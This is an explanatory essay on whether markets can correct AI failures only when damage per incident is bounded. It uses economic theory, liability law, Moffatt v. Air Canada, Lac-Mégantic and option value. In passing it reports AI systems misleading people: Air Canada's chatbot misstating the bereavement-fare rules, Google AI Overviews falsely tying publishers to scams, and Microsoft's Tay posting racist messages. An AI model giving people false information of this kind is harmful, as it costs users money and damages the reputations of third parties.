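# Bounded damage as a condition for markets to learn from AI failures

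## How does a market correct a product that fails?

When a product fails, its seller loses money and buyers, and so changes the product or withdraws it. Economists use versions of this process to explain why most products work tolerably well even though no authority checks them all. Restaurants that give their customers food poisoning, for example, tend to close. Courts add to the pressure by making sellers pay for the harm they cause, and competitors spread the improvement by copying the designs that cause less trouble.

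People now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that an AI system that gives customers false answers or wrecks their files will lose those customers, so the market will favor well-behaved AI and do much of what regulators would otherwise have to do. This is probably right for many products, but it depends on bounded damage, a condition people rarely state because ordinary commerce nearly always meets it. Damage is bounded when there is a credible ceiling on the harm from one incident, low enough that payers, victims and rivals survive to pay for the failure and learn from it.

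### Loss, exit and revision

A market begins to correct a product when somebody notices that it has failed. Suppose a toaster starts a kitchen fire. The kitchen's owner bears the loss first, and a refund, lawsuit or insurance claim then shifts some of it to the manufacturer. Without that transfer, the manufacturer has much less reason to act. Other buyers hear about the fire and choose a different toaster. Facing claims and falling sales, the manufacturer redesigns the heating element, stops making toasters or goes bankrupt. Rival manufacturers take one apart and fix the same fault in their own toasters before it causes a fire.

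Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways that dissatisfied customers respond to a product. They can stop buying it, which he calls exit, or complain, which he calls voice. Lowenstein (2025) gives the example of a diner with an overcooked hamburger. If the diner tells the waitress, the message is clear, though she may ignore it. If the diner never returns, the owner has to guess why. Hirschman thought that easy exit weakens voice because the customers most likely to complain have already left. He also thought that a complaint carries weight only if the customer could leave.

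Whether a product is corrected more by customers leaving or by customers complaining depends on the market. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) built a model in which customers are more likely to complain in concentrated markets, and tested it on tweets to major US airlines. If their result carries over to AI, where a handful of companies sell the strongest models, complaints may do more than departures to correct products.

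Hirschman described customers putting pressure on one seller, while Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, explained how a whole industry can improve even if no firm knows which choices will be profitable. Firms cannot maximise profit, he argued, because each choice has a range of possible outcomes and these ranges overlap. Instead, firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their reasoning. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might think they chose it wisely. Firms also improve through conscious effort. They copy what visibly successful firms seem to have in common, and sometimes find improvements by accident when they copy badly.

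This process selects for profit, so it eliminates misbehaviour only to the extent that misbehaviour reduces the seller's profit. A firm's survival is also weak evidence that it has been careful, because firms can survive by luck. Alchian illustrated this with a calculation by the mathematician Émile Borel. If two million Parisians paired off and tossed coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, with each pair playing until the first winner's lead was gone, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. To tell skill from luck in a long-lived firm, or in an AI company with a clean record, an observer needs to know how many firms started and how large, risky and frequent their bets were.

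Alchian also doubted that a single firm could find the best product by trial and error. The firm would have to know whether each trial had succeeded, and each step toward the best product would have to be an improvement. Otherwise it could get stuck with a product that is better than any close variant but worse than a very different one. When conditions keep changing, the firm can't meaningfully compare one trial with the next, and "Trial and error becomes survival or death." AI companies closely resemble this case because they replace their models every few months and sell them for new uses. The industry can still learn because many firms try many things and those that fail drop out. A market can therefore correct a failed product even if the firm that made it goes out of business, provided that other firms are still trying different approaches.

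### A chatbot and a bereavement fare

The claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), for a few hundred Canadian dollars, went through nearly the whole sequence. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's answer, people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy, on a page linked from the answer, excluded applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, C$794.98 out and C$845.38 back, applied for the discount on 17 November, and did not get it.

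At this point the buyer bore the whole loss, and Moffatt tried voice, exchanging emails with Air Canada that winter. In February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the company had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline also offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt reported not accepting. Moffatt then went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia.

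Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and found the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. The order moved the loss from the buyer to the seller by requiring Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

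It is less clear what Air Canada changed after the ruling. Ars Technica reported in February 2024 that the airline would comply and considered the matter closed, and that the chatbot seemed to have gone from the website. The airline did not confirm that it had removed the chatbot, and if it did, the ruling may not have been the reason. There is also no sign that passengers left Air Canada over the affair. The embarrassment probably hurt the airline more than paying the C$812.02, and a lawyer quoted in National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* wondered whether it should have settled.

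Lawyers passed the lesson on to other companies. Business Law Today recommended that firms using AI tools warn consumers of the tools' limits, adopt internal policies that protect privacy, and train the systems to give accurate results. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the *Air Canada* case as Incident 639, where any rival can look it up.

The Air Canada chatbot may not have been AI in the current sense. National Magazine reported that an Air Canada spokesperson described it as older than generative AI, the kind that composes new text or images. The tribunal heard no evidence about how it worked. This matters little for who paid, but it affects how the company can fix the mistake. If a programmer wrote the bad answer, a programmer can rewrite it. A company whose chatbot composes each answer afresh can make the mistake rarer, but will find it much harder to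 be sure that it is gone.

### What the sequence needs

Moffatt's claim got as far as it did because each step had what it required:

- Somebody has to be able to see the failure. Moffatt had a screenshot, and the airline's own page contradicted it.
- Somebody has to be able to pay. C$812.02 is a trivial sum for an airline, and a tribunal with the power to order the payment already existed.
- Buyers need somewhere else to go, as Air Canada's passengers do on a route like Vancouver to Toronto.
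- The seller and its rivals need time to revise before the next failure does worse. A year passed between the airline's admission and the ruling, and nothing terrible happened in it.

Most items on this list depend on bounded damage, because a large enough loss can leave no one to pay for it, and perhaps no buyers or time either. An incident is one event, or one linked chain of events, in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. In Moffatt's case, the incident was the purchase of two full-price tickets because of a wrong answer. Severity is how much harm one incident does, measured in money, lives or another stated unit. In this case it was C$650.88.

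The damage was also bounded, because a wrong answer about a discount can hardly cost a passenger more than the fare. If the chatbot had given ten thousand bereaved passengers the same answer, and each had lost as much as Moffatt, the total would have been about C$6.5 million, which a large airline can pay.

The third requirement, a buyer who can leave, is unmet more often than the Air Canada case suggests. Third parties harmed by a product never bought it, so they cannot stop buying it. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) describes how Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, though none of the cited sources did. The publishers could not remove the summaries by giving up Google, but they could sue. On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable, rejecting the defence that users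 know AI can be wrong and can check the sources.

Lawsuits of this kind can substitute for customers leaving. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are all making businesses pay when chatbots invent answers. Such lawsuits work best when the victim can identify a defendant who has money.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classified 499 publicly reported incidents by who suffered, and found that most harmed third parties, meaning people or organisations that had not interacted with the system. The most common cause, in 198 incidents, was malicious use such as fraud, disinformation and fake pornography of real people.

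Li and colleagues found that generative AI mostly harms people other than its direct users, which is a serious difficulty for the claim that misbehaving AI loses customers. A fraudster who clones a voice to rob a family has no reason to switch supplier, because the tool did what the fraudster wanted. Li and colleagues conclude that developers rarely have an incentive to protect outsiders, and that regulators or other outside bodies will have to supply one. Their proportions may be skewed, because news coverage favours deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video) and the researchers assumed the worst case where a report left the actual harm unclear. An earlier analysis they discuss, of 639 incidents across all kinds of AI, found that most harm fell on the direct user. They attribute the difference to generative AI. If so, the market argument is weaker for generative AI, the kind now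 spreading fastest, than for older kinds.

### What organisations do after an AI incident

The best evidence on the last steps, revision and copying, is thin and rather discouraging. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. The database was inspired by aviation, where investigators publish what went wrong and the whole industry can then fix it. Since 2023 its editors have tagged reports in which the organisation that developed a system, or put it into use, publicly acknowledges an incident. They had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, but the paper found that 97% of these reports did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Many recorded the reactions of victims or legislators, or quoted a spokesperson blaming somebody else.

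That left five official statements. The paper gives the total number of reports as 64 in one place and 163 in another, and only 163 fits the 97% figure. The five included a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch, and a security company's report on a patrol robot that had collided with a toddler in a shopping centre. Each organisation promised to learn and improve but did not say what it had learnt or would do differently.

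A company can repair a product without announcing it. Air Canada's known response to Moffatt's complaint was a private email, and a year later its chatbot seemed to be gone. Neither was the kind of public statement the editors were looking for, so the count probably understates how often sellers revise their products. It better reflects how much rivals can copy, and it weakens that step of the optimistic argument, because a repair that nobody describes helps only the firm that made it.

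The response also seems to depend on who was harmed. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay offended its users, but opened a formal investigation within a month when a different incident harmed an organisation. Among incidents with tagged responses, Richards and colleagues found only seven in which a system built and run by the same company harmed its users. In three of them, the authorities held the company to account, partly under existing trading and data law. Most of the others led to little more than an acknowledgement or a feature being temporarily switched off. When something went wrong with a business's use of another company's large language model, the researchers found no response from the big technology firms that had built the models. These comparisons are suggestive at most, because they rest on a handful of cases from a database that relies on mostly English-language press.

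Some of the strongest reactions followed incidents with no identifiable company behind them, and 80% of such incidents involved deepfakes. In Westfield, New Jersey, students circulated fake nude images of girls at their high school in 2023. The victims had no supplier they could stop buying from. Parents organised, the police investigated, one of the girls and her mother went to Washington to lobby, and the state committed to drafting a law against making and sharing such images.

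## Why does market correction break down when one loss is too large?

Air Canada could easily pay Moffatt C$812.02. When a seller causes more harm than its assets and insurance can cover, some victims go without compensation, and the prospect of this also changes how carefully the seller behaves beforehand. Economists call such a seller judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause an accident. This person will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

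### The cap on what a firm can lose

Let p be the chance that a firm causes an accident in a given year, L the harm the accident would do, and A the firm's assets. The expected annual harm is p × L. The firm's own expected annual cost is p times the smaller of L and A, because nobody can collect more than the firm has. When L is smaller than A, the two amounts are equal, so a firm protecting its own money also protects its potential victims.

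Now suppose that p is 0.1%, L is $500 billion and A is $10 billion. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the firm's expected cost is only $10 million, or 2% of the harm. These numbers are illustrative because nobody has a trustworthy estimate of p for an AI company.

The gap matters most when the firm decides how much to spend on safety. Suppose a safety programme would halve the risk. It would reduce expected harm by $250 million a year, so it is worth up to that much to the public. It would save the firm $5 million a year, so a firm that cares only about money will turn it down at $6 million. If L rises to $5 trillion, the programme is worth ten times as much to the public but still $5 million to the firm. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil made this point in Noema about an AI system that kills a million people. Once the damages have bankrupted the company and used up its insurance,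 the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

This arithmetic assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless. Shavell showed that the negligence rule gives judgment-proof firms a stronger reason to take care, because proper care removes the liability instead of making it less likely. If the law required the safety programme, the firm would save its whole $10 million by complying, so it would spend up to $10 million, which is twice as much as before but still a small fraction of $250 million.

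Shavell also found that judgment-proof firms take on too many risky activities. A utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it would bear so little of them. Such firms also have less reason to insure. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that others would otherwise bear. For the AI firm above, the share would be 98%.

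The best evidence that real firms behave like this comes from oil and gas. In 2001 Texas passed a law that required drillers to buy insurance against damage beyond their own assets. If small drillers had been relying on bankruptcy to protect them, they should have reacted more than large ones, and they did. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers' violations of water protection rules fell noticeably, while large drillers' did not change. The study behind this finding, Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), also found that small firms produced less and that most of their output moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

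Firms can also become harder to sue by transferring their liabilities to poorer companies. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue oil and gas wells in the United States are especially likely to pass to low-revenue firms. The transferred wells produce about as much as before, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. Some of these sales may simply move wells to operators with lower costs. But a sale can also leave the liability for an unplugged well with a company that has little money to cover it.

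### Are AI companies judgment-proof?

Whether a loss is too large depends on the company as well as the size of the loss. Some companies are judgment-proof even against ordinary failures. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes young firms that sell automated legal help to thousands of users at low cost. If the software makes the same mistake for all of them, the firm may be unable to cover even a fraction of the total damage, though each user's loss may be small.

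In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked whether a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, chose that figure because it seems to be about the most that one company can insure. He judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would survive, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere plausibly would not, and the survival of OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on whether their investors stayed confident. The leading start-ups have grown a great deal since he made these judgments in mid-2025.

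Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that judgment-proofness, a company's inability to pay for all the damage it causes, is not the AI industry's main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, against a major accident. The race for market share seems to him a stronger influence on how these companies treat safety.

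He may be right about a $20 billion loss, but he based that figure on what insurers can cover, and the worst accidents could cost far more. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate, and in those cases the cap would apply to the largest companies as well.

A is larger than a balance sheet suggests, because a bankrupt firm's owners also lose its future profits. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, largely because they expected such profits. If A is $300 billion, the firm bears 60% of the expected harm when L is $500 billion, which is a serious incentive to prevent it, but only 6% when L is $5 trillion.

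A firm's wish to survive can also make it less safe. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the effect depends on what is most likely to put the firm out of business. If that is an accident, the firm may take even more care than it should. If it is poor profits, the firm cuts safety spending to survive and takes less care than the simple judgment-proof model predicts. An AI start-up that loses billions a year while competing for customers probably has more to fear from poor profits.

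### Customers and investors

When courts cannot collect enough from a firm, its customers and investors might still punish it. Customers do this most reliably when they are hurt themselves. If an oil rig fouls a coast, the drivers who buy the petrol lose nothing, and they may even gain if low spending on safety keeps the price down. Some may boycott the company anyway, but out of conscience rather than because they lost anything.

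Weil (2024) argues in *The limits of liability* that advanced AI resembles an oil rig because developers and their customers get most of the benefit, while people who have no say bear most of the risk. These people have no purchases to stop making, so they can influence the developer only through liability, and the developer can't pay more than its assets. A very large accident is also likely to harm many people besides customers, so customers leaving helps least in the accidents that are hardest to compensate.

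Limited liability means shareholders can lose only the value of their shares, unless a court makes an exception. Suppose the $10 billion firm is considering a shortcut that would add $50 million a year to its profits and create the 0.1% risk of a $500 billion accident. The shareholders gain $50 million and bear $10 million in expected losses, so they have reason to approve. Everyone else bears $490 million in expected losses. Investors who own shares across the whole economy might object, because the accident would also damage their other companies, but they would have to know about the shortcut and have enough votes to stop it.

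### Risks that end the sequence

The firm will probably take the same risk again the next year. If the accident would put the firm out of business, it must avoid the accident every year to survive. With a yearly risk of p, and each year independent of the others, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% a year, the chance of surviving 50 years is about 60%, and 100 years about 37%. Each decision to carry on could still look reasonable, because the risk in any one year is only 1%.

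The n in the formula counts trials, which need not be years. A company that releases ten systems a year, each with a 0.1% chance of ending in ruin, has about a 1% chance of ruin each year.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, call a loss that allows no recovery "ruin". They argue that anyone who keeps taking a tiny risk of ruin will eventually be ruined, so policy makers should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. This seems too strong. If the risk is one in ten thousand a year, the cumulative chance of ruin takes about 6,900 years to reach one half, and people might accept that risk for a large enough benefit.

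The conclusion also requires the risk to stay roughly constant. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 98%. Taleb and colleagues add that ruin does infinite harm, so no benefit can justify any nonzero chance of it. Taken literally, this would rule out almost anything with a conceivable path to extinction.

People usually find out how dangerous something is by seeing the harm it does. If the harm is ruin, the evidence comes too late to use, and a clean record up to that point proves little. For the risk to halve every year, people would have to learn how to reduce it from something else, such as smaller failures, tests or theory.

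A bet can have a high average return and still ruin almost everyone who keeps taking it. For example, a coin toss might triple a gambler's stake on heads and take all of it on tails. Each toss multiplies the stake by 1.5 on average, so a gambler who looks only at the average will bet everything every time. After ten tosses, the average holding is about 58 times the original stake. But only about one gambler in 1,024 has any money left, and that gambler has 59,049 times the original stake.

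Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, argue that such averages mean little to a decision-maker who lives through only one of the possible outcomes. They propose judging a gamble by how wealth grows over time. Peters has made much larger claims for this idea, and three economists have attacked them, concluding that his work rests on elementary misunderstandings (Erasmus School of Economics, *Paper by Peter Wakker and Tong Wang published in prestigious journal*). The dispute doesn't change the conclusion about the coin toss, because standard economics also advises against it for anyone sufficiently averse to losing everything.

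An investor who backed all 1,024 gamblers would collect close to the average. Buyers in the kind of industry Alchian described are in a similar position, because they can turn to other firms when some fail. But a country has nothing similar to fall back on if the whole country is ruined, and neither does humanity if all of it is.

### Three meanings of "bounded"

Whether a loss is too large depends on who has to survive it. "Bounded" damage from AI may mean damage that stays within the firm's capital, insurers' capacity or society's ability to recover.

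When a firm has enough capital to cover the damage it causes, the whole sequence of market correction can run, because the firm is still there to change the product. In 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit, which compensated third parties without putting the company out of business. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is using some of its own funds to pay, and that AI companies may set aside investors' money for such costs because they cannot buy as much insurance as they would like.

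Insurance lets a firm cover a larger loss by spreading it over many policyholders. Trout estimates that the most heavily insured companies have cover in the low tens of billions of dollars, and certainly no more than $20 billion. American property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion in surplus, but that money also has to back every other policy they have sold. A $500 billion accident would be smaller than that surplus but far larger than the cover any one company seems able to buy.

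When losses exceed what insurers can cover, victims and taxpayers bear the rest. Trout notes that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail or to leave disaster victims without help, which gives firms one more reason to worry less about very large losses. Society's ability to recover is also hard to express in money because it depends on having enough people, working institutions and time, and there is no agreed figure for the largest loss it could recover from.

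These ceilings can be far apart, so two people who agree that damage from AI is bounded may still disagree about most of the consequences. If society can recover from the damage but it exceeds the firm's capital, many victims go unpaid and the firm has too little reason to prevent the accident.

### Does a bankrupt firm still teach its rivals?

An optimist can reply, following Alchian, that the failed firm need not survive as long as its rivals learn from its failure. A railway disaster in Quebec is a fair test of this reply because the railway had far too little money to pay for the damage.

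Shortly before one in the morning on 6 July 2013, an unattended Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway train began to roll downhill. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*, it travelled about 7.2 miles and reached 65 miles an hour. Sixty-three tank cars of crude oil derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic. The fires and explosions destroyed 40 buildings and killed 47 people.

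The railway had a liability policy with a limit of US$25 million for each occurrence (Canadian Underwriter, 2015). It went bankrupt and sold for $15.85 million, according to a press report on the website OKthePK. The policy limit and the sale price together come to roughly a tenth of the C$450 million that about 25 other companies agreed to pay into a settlement fund (National Observer, 2015). *Canada to Hold Shippers, Railways Fully Accountable for Oil-Train Derailments* (Dawid, 2015) reports that Canada also contributed C$155 million to the rebuilding. Insurers could have covered much more, since other firms hold policies in the billions, but the railway had not bought the cover, as Shavell's model predicts for a firm with few assets.

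Other railways did learn from the Lac-Mégantic disaster, at least partly because they were ordered to. Transport Canada's *Support for the people of Lac-Mégantic* describes an emergency directive to all rail operators and an order that made railways develop longer-term safety rules. Its *Mandatory minimum insurance requirements for railways* (2016) addressed the shortage of money by announcing compulsory cover of between C$25 million and C$1 billion, depending on the type and volume of dangerous goods a railway carries. The knowledge therefore survived the firm's collapse, as the optimist argues, but it is less clear that rival railways would have made the same changes without a regulator.

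A study of rocket and satellite launches also supports the optimist. Vinit Desai and Peter Madsen found that organisations learned more from failed launches than from successful ones and lost that knowledge more slowly, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). But a failed launch usually destroys only a rocket and its cargo, so the organisation can build another.

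Even when the rivals survive, knowing about a danger does not give them a reason to spend money on it. A rival that watches a $10 billion company go bankrupt over a $500 billion accident learns what went wrong. But if the rival is also worth $10 billion, its expected cost is still only $10 billion times the probability of an accident, so it will make the cheap repairs and may skip the expensive ones. Small Texas drillers presumably knew before 2001 that oil pollutes water, but their violations fell when they had to start paying premiums. A bankruptcy can also change rivals' incentives if it frightens their lenders, insurers or regulators. When losses exceed a firm's capital, most of the improvement in rivals' safety probably depends on these outsiders.

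The optimistic view that markets can still learn from a very large loss also assumes that the failed company's rivals survive. They might not if several companies rely on the same faulty model, or if the accident wrecks the power supply and banks they all use. Even then, new firms can eventually replace the old ones and read the investigators' reports, as long as society can recover.

Market correction fails when a loss exceeds society's power to recover, because somebody must be left who can study the failure and build something safer. The Lac-Mégantic rail disaster killed 47 people and cost several hundred million dollars, a loss far below that point for Canada. The town itself may have been much closer to that point, since it lost a large part of its centre and could not have rebuilt without outside money.

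## Is it the size of a failure or its irreversibility that prevents learning?

Canadian railways learned from the Lac-Mégantic disaster, although nobody could undo the deaths and the railway responsible could not pay for the damage. So a failure can be large and its harm permanent without preventing learning. In the 1970s and 1980s, political scientists argued about what does prevent learning, mostly with nuclear power and industrial chemicals in mind.

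### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

A few days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, defended his article "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All". He objected to the rule that nobody should try anything without a guarantee against error, which he thought people were proposing in order to stop nuclear power. He argued that under this rule nobody could do anything new, and the steam engine would never have survived. First models are rarely reliable, and people remove the faults by using them. People can't improve a second generation by learning from a first that nobody built. Proving that no harm will occur means ruling out one imagined accident after another, which uses up resources that people will need when something they didn't imagine happens.

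Wildavsky distinguished anticipation (preventing harm) from resilience (recovering from it). On his account, people deliberately take on small dangers so that they will face fewer large ones. But he wanted a balance between anticipation and resilience, and accepted that a society relying on resilience alone would face more trouble than it could respond to. He also said he would want to restrict nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the energy industry, because a country with several sources of energy can cope when one fails.

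A year earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, had conceded more. They wrote that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. But people can imagine an unlimited number of disasters, so a society might overlook the one that destroys it, or exhaust itself guarding against others that would never have happened.

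Wildavsky agreed that trial and error is the wrong method for losses beyond recovery, but he doubted that anyone could identify those losses beforehand. In *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, a chapter of his book *Searching for Safety*, he argued that anticipation is the better strategy only when people know what will go wrong, when it will happen, how to prevent it and how much prevention is enough, and then act on that knowledge.

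Martin Katzman, who reviewed the book for the Cato Institute's journal in 1988, thought that prevention is worthwhile for familiar technologies whose accidents are not catastrophic. He suggested that for unfamiliar ones it may be cheaper to build a general ability to respond. His advice doesn't cover the hardest case, an unfamiliar technology that could cause a catastrophe. People may know too little about it to prevent the accident, and they may not recover afterwards. Much of the worry about advanced AI is that it could be such a technology.

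### Why trial and error worked for pesticides

Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, began with a puzzle. Americans had lived for decades with nuclear reactors and toxic chemicals, amid dire warnings, and no catastrophe had happened in the United States. That surprised them, because such technologies have four features that ought to defeat trial and error:

- One trial can affect a very large area, even the whole globe.
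- Some errors are partly or wholly irreversible. A contaminated aquifer takes centuries to recover, and an extinct species never does.
- Evidence of harm can be slow to arrive. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer.
- There may be too many hazards to watch. American industry was using more than 60,000 chemicals.

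Pesticides have all four features, yet Morone and Woodhouse found that farmers and regulators learned a good deal about them by trial and error. Beekeepers noticed their bees dying soon after farmers began using inorganic pesticides in the 1870s. Entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed it as usual and found that most of the bees died. By the 1890s, advisers were telling orchardists to spray after the blossom had gone, and the orchardists, who needed the bees, quickly did so.

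People learned more slowly when the harm fell on somebody else. For about ten years, the US Department of Agriculture tried with little success to teach growers about arsenic residues on fruit. Then a British family fell ill after eating imported American apples. British newspapers published nearly a thousand articles, cartoons and editorials about it in late 1925 and early 1926, and the British government threatened to ban American produce. Exporters soon limited the arsenic on fruit for Britain. Fruit for Americans improved more gradually, because the farm lobby in Congress was strong. The buyers who could stop buying American fruit therefore got safer fruit first.

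Morone and Woodhouse admit that luck played a part, since the ecosystem had been more forgiving than anyone could reasonably expect. They also describe five strategies regulators used to improve on luck: protecting against the worst outcomes, erring on the side of caution, testing for dangers in advance, learning from experience, and setting priorities among hazards.

The National Institutes of Health came closest to using all five when it regulated recombinant DNA research, which splices genetic material from one organism into another. In the mid-1970s, many people feared that altered bacteria would escape and start an epidemic. The agency prohibited six classes of experiment and required containment for the rest, so that an escaped organism would be very unlikely to establish itself outside. Researchers then tested worst cases, starting with the bacterium that most laboratories used. When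 the tests and ordinary experience revealed no harm, the agency relaxed its rules step by step.

In this case regulators limited the possible damage when nobody could be sure that it was already bounded, and then proceeded by trial and error within that limit. Morone and Woodhouse recommend the same approach for other dangerous technologies, but they note that recombinant DNA was unusually easy to contain and test. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, could not learn much by melting down a reactor on purpose, because a meltdown can follow many different courses and even several tests would probably have been inconclusive.

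They conclude that trial and error works well when errors are bearably mild and intelligible evidence of them arrives fairly promptly. They leave out irreversibility, one of their original four obstacles, presumably because they count it as a kind of severity. Counting it that way seems to be a mistake, because the size of the harm doesn't measure the value of being able to stop.

### What is it worth to be able to stop?

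When a decision can't be reversed and better information is on its way, keeping the decision open has value. Economists call this quasi-option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked it out in 1974.

Suppose a company can release a system that earns 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that the system is dangerous, in which case it will earn nothing in period two and do harm of 100 instead. Running it during period one reveals whether it is dangerous. The company's choices have these average values:

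- If it releases the system and can stop it, it earns 10 in period one and has an 80% chance of earning 10 in period two. The total is 10 + 8 = 18.
- If it releases the system and can't stop it, it also faces a 20% chance of harm of 100. The total is 10 + 8 − 20 = −2.
- If it waits, learns during period one whether the system is dangerous, and releases it only if it is safe, it gives up the first 10. The total is 0 + 8 = 8.

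If the harm were 80 instead of 100, an unstoppable release would be worth +2. A company that asked only whether benefits exceed harms would go ahead, even though waiting would be worth 8. An unstoppable release beats waiting only if the harm is below 50. In this example, the size of the harm matters only if the company cannot stop the system. A stoppable system would be worth 18 even if the harm were 10,000, because the company would switch it off before the harm occurred.

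The example also answers one of Wildavsky's objections, that there is no point in adding "Let's be conservative" at the end of a risk assessment that already weighs each outcome by how likely and how awful it is. The company in the example compares averages without adding any caution, and waiting has the better average because it brings information that the company can still use.

But waiting is worth 8 only if the information arrives without deployment. If people can discover the danger only by using the system, a company that waits will know no more in period two than in period one. Releasing an unstoppable system in period two would be worth 8 − 20 = −12, so the company would never release it, and waiting would be worth nothing. Wildavsky made this point when he wrote that people anticipate risks from experience or from theory, and that if experience is unsafe, they have only theory left.

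Waiting can also do harm, which cautious people tend to ignore. In *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky complain that supporters of the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty is no reason to delay protection, assume that regulation itself does no harm to health. In the example, the company gives up 10 in period one by waiting. If the system were medical, that loss might include lives the system would have saved.

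Much of the disagreement about caution depends on how much people can learn about a dangerous technology without using it. Laboratory tests taught biologists a lot about recombinant DNA, but tests on small reactors left large uncertainties about accidents in big ones. For AI, how much people can learn this way probably varies from one danger to another. A developer can test whether a model gives wrong answers about fares much more easily than it can test what happens when millions of people rely on the model for years.

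### Size crossed with reversibility

An irreversible harm is one that people can't undo, or can undo only over a very long time. The people responsible can often still stop doing what caused it. Nobody can reverse a death in a toaster fire, but the manufacturer can stop selling the toaster. If the cause can't be stopped, as with an organism that spreads by itself, the harm continues even after everyone understands it.

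The table sorts some cases by the size of the harm and by whether people can undo it. Some of the AI cases are hypothetical.

| | People can undo the harm | Nobody can undo the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Small harm** | A faulty toaster that the shop replaces. An airline chatbot's wrong answer about a fare. | A death in a toaster fire. Fake nude images of a school's pupils, which stay in circulation. |
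| **Large harm** | A serious recession. A bad update to a popular AI model that halts work at thousands of firms until the provider restores the old version. | The extinction of a species that supports a major food chain. A dangerous AI model that anyone can copy because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work. |

Markets deal best with small failures that money can repair, such as Moffatt's fare. Markets can learn just as much from small permanent harms, because almost everyone survives to respond. Whether the seller responds depends on whether the victims can make it pay, and the girls in Westfield had no seller to pursue.

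Judgment-proof firms, which lack the assets to pay for all the harm they cause, create the most trouble when the harm is large but repairable. A country can recover from a recession and study its causes, but these firms have too little reason to act on the findings.

When the harm is both large and permanent, people may learn exactly what went wrong but be unable to use what they learned. A developer that regrets publishing a model's weights can keep the next model's weights private, but copies of the old weights will remain. The lesson helps only if the old model hasn't done so much damage that the next release no longer matters.

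A large failure prevents learning when it removes the people who would learn from it, or their reasons to act. People can't correct an irreversible failure, but they can still learn to avoid repeating it, unless it is also large enough to remove them or their reasons to act.

### How delay makes failures larger

The time people take to notice a failure is a third variable, and it can move the failure from one cell of the table to another. Suppose a flaw does $1 million of harm a month. If users notice it after a month and the seller takes another month to fix it, the total is $2 million. If they notice it only after 25 years, as with DDT, the total is $301 million.

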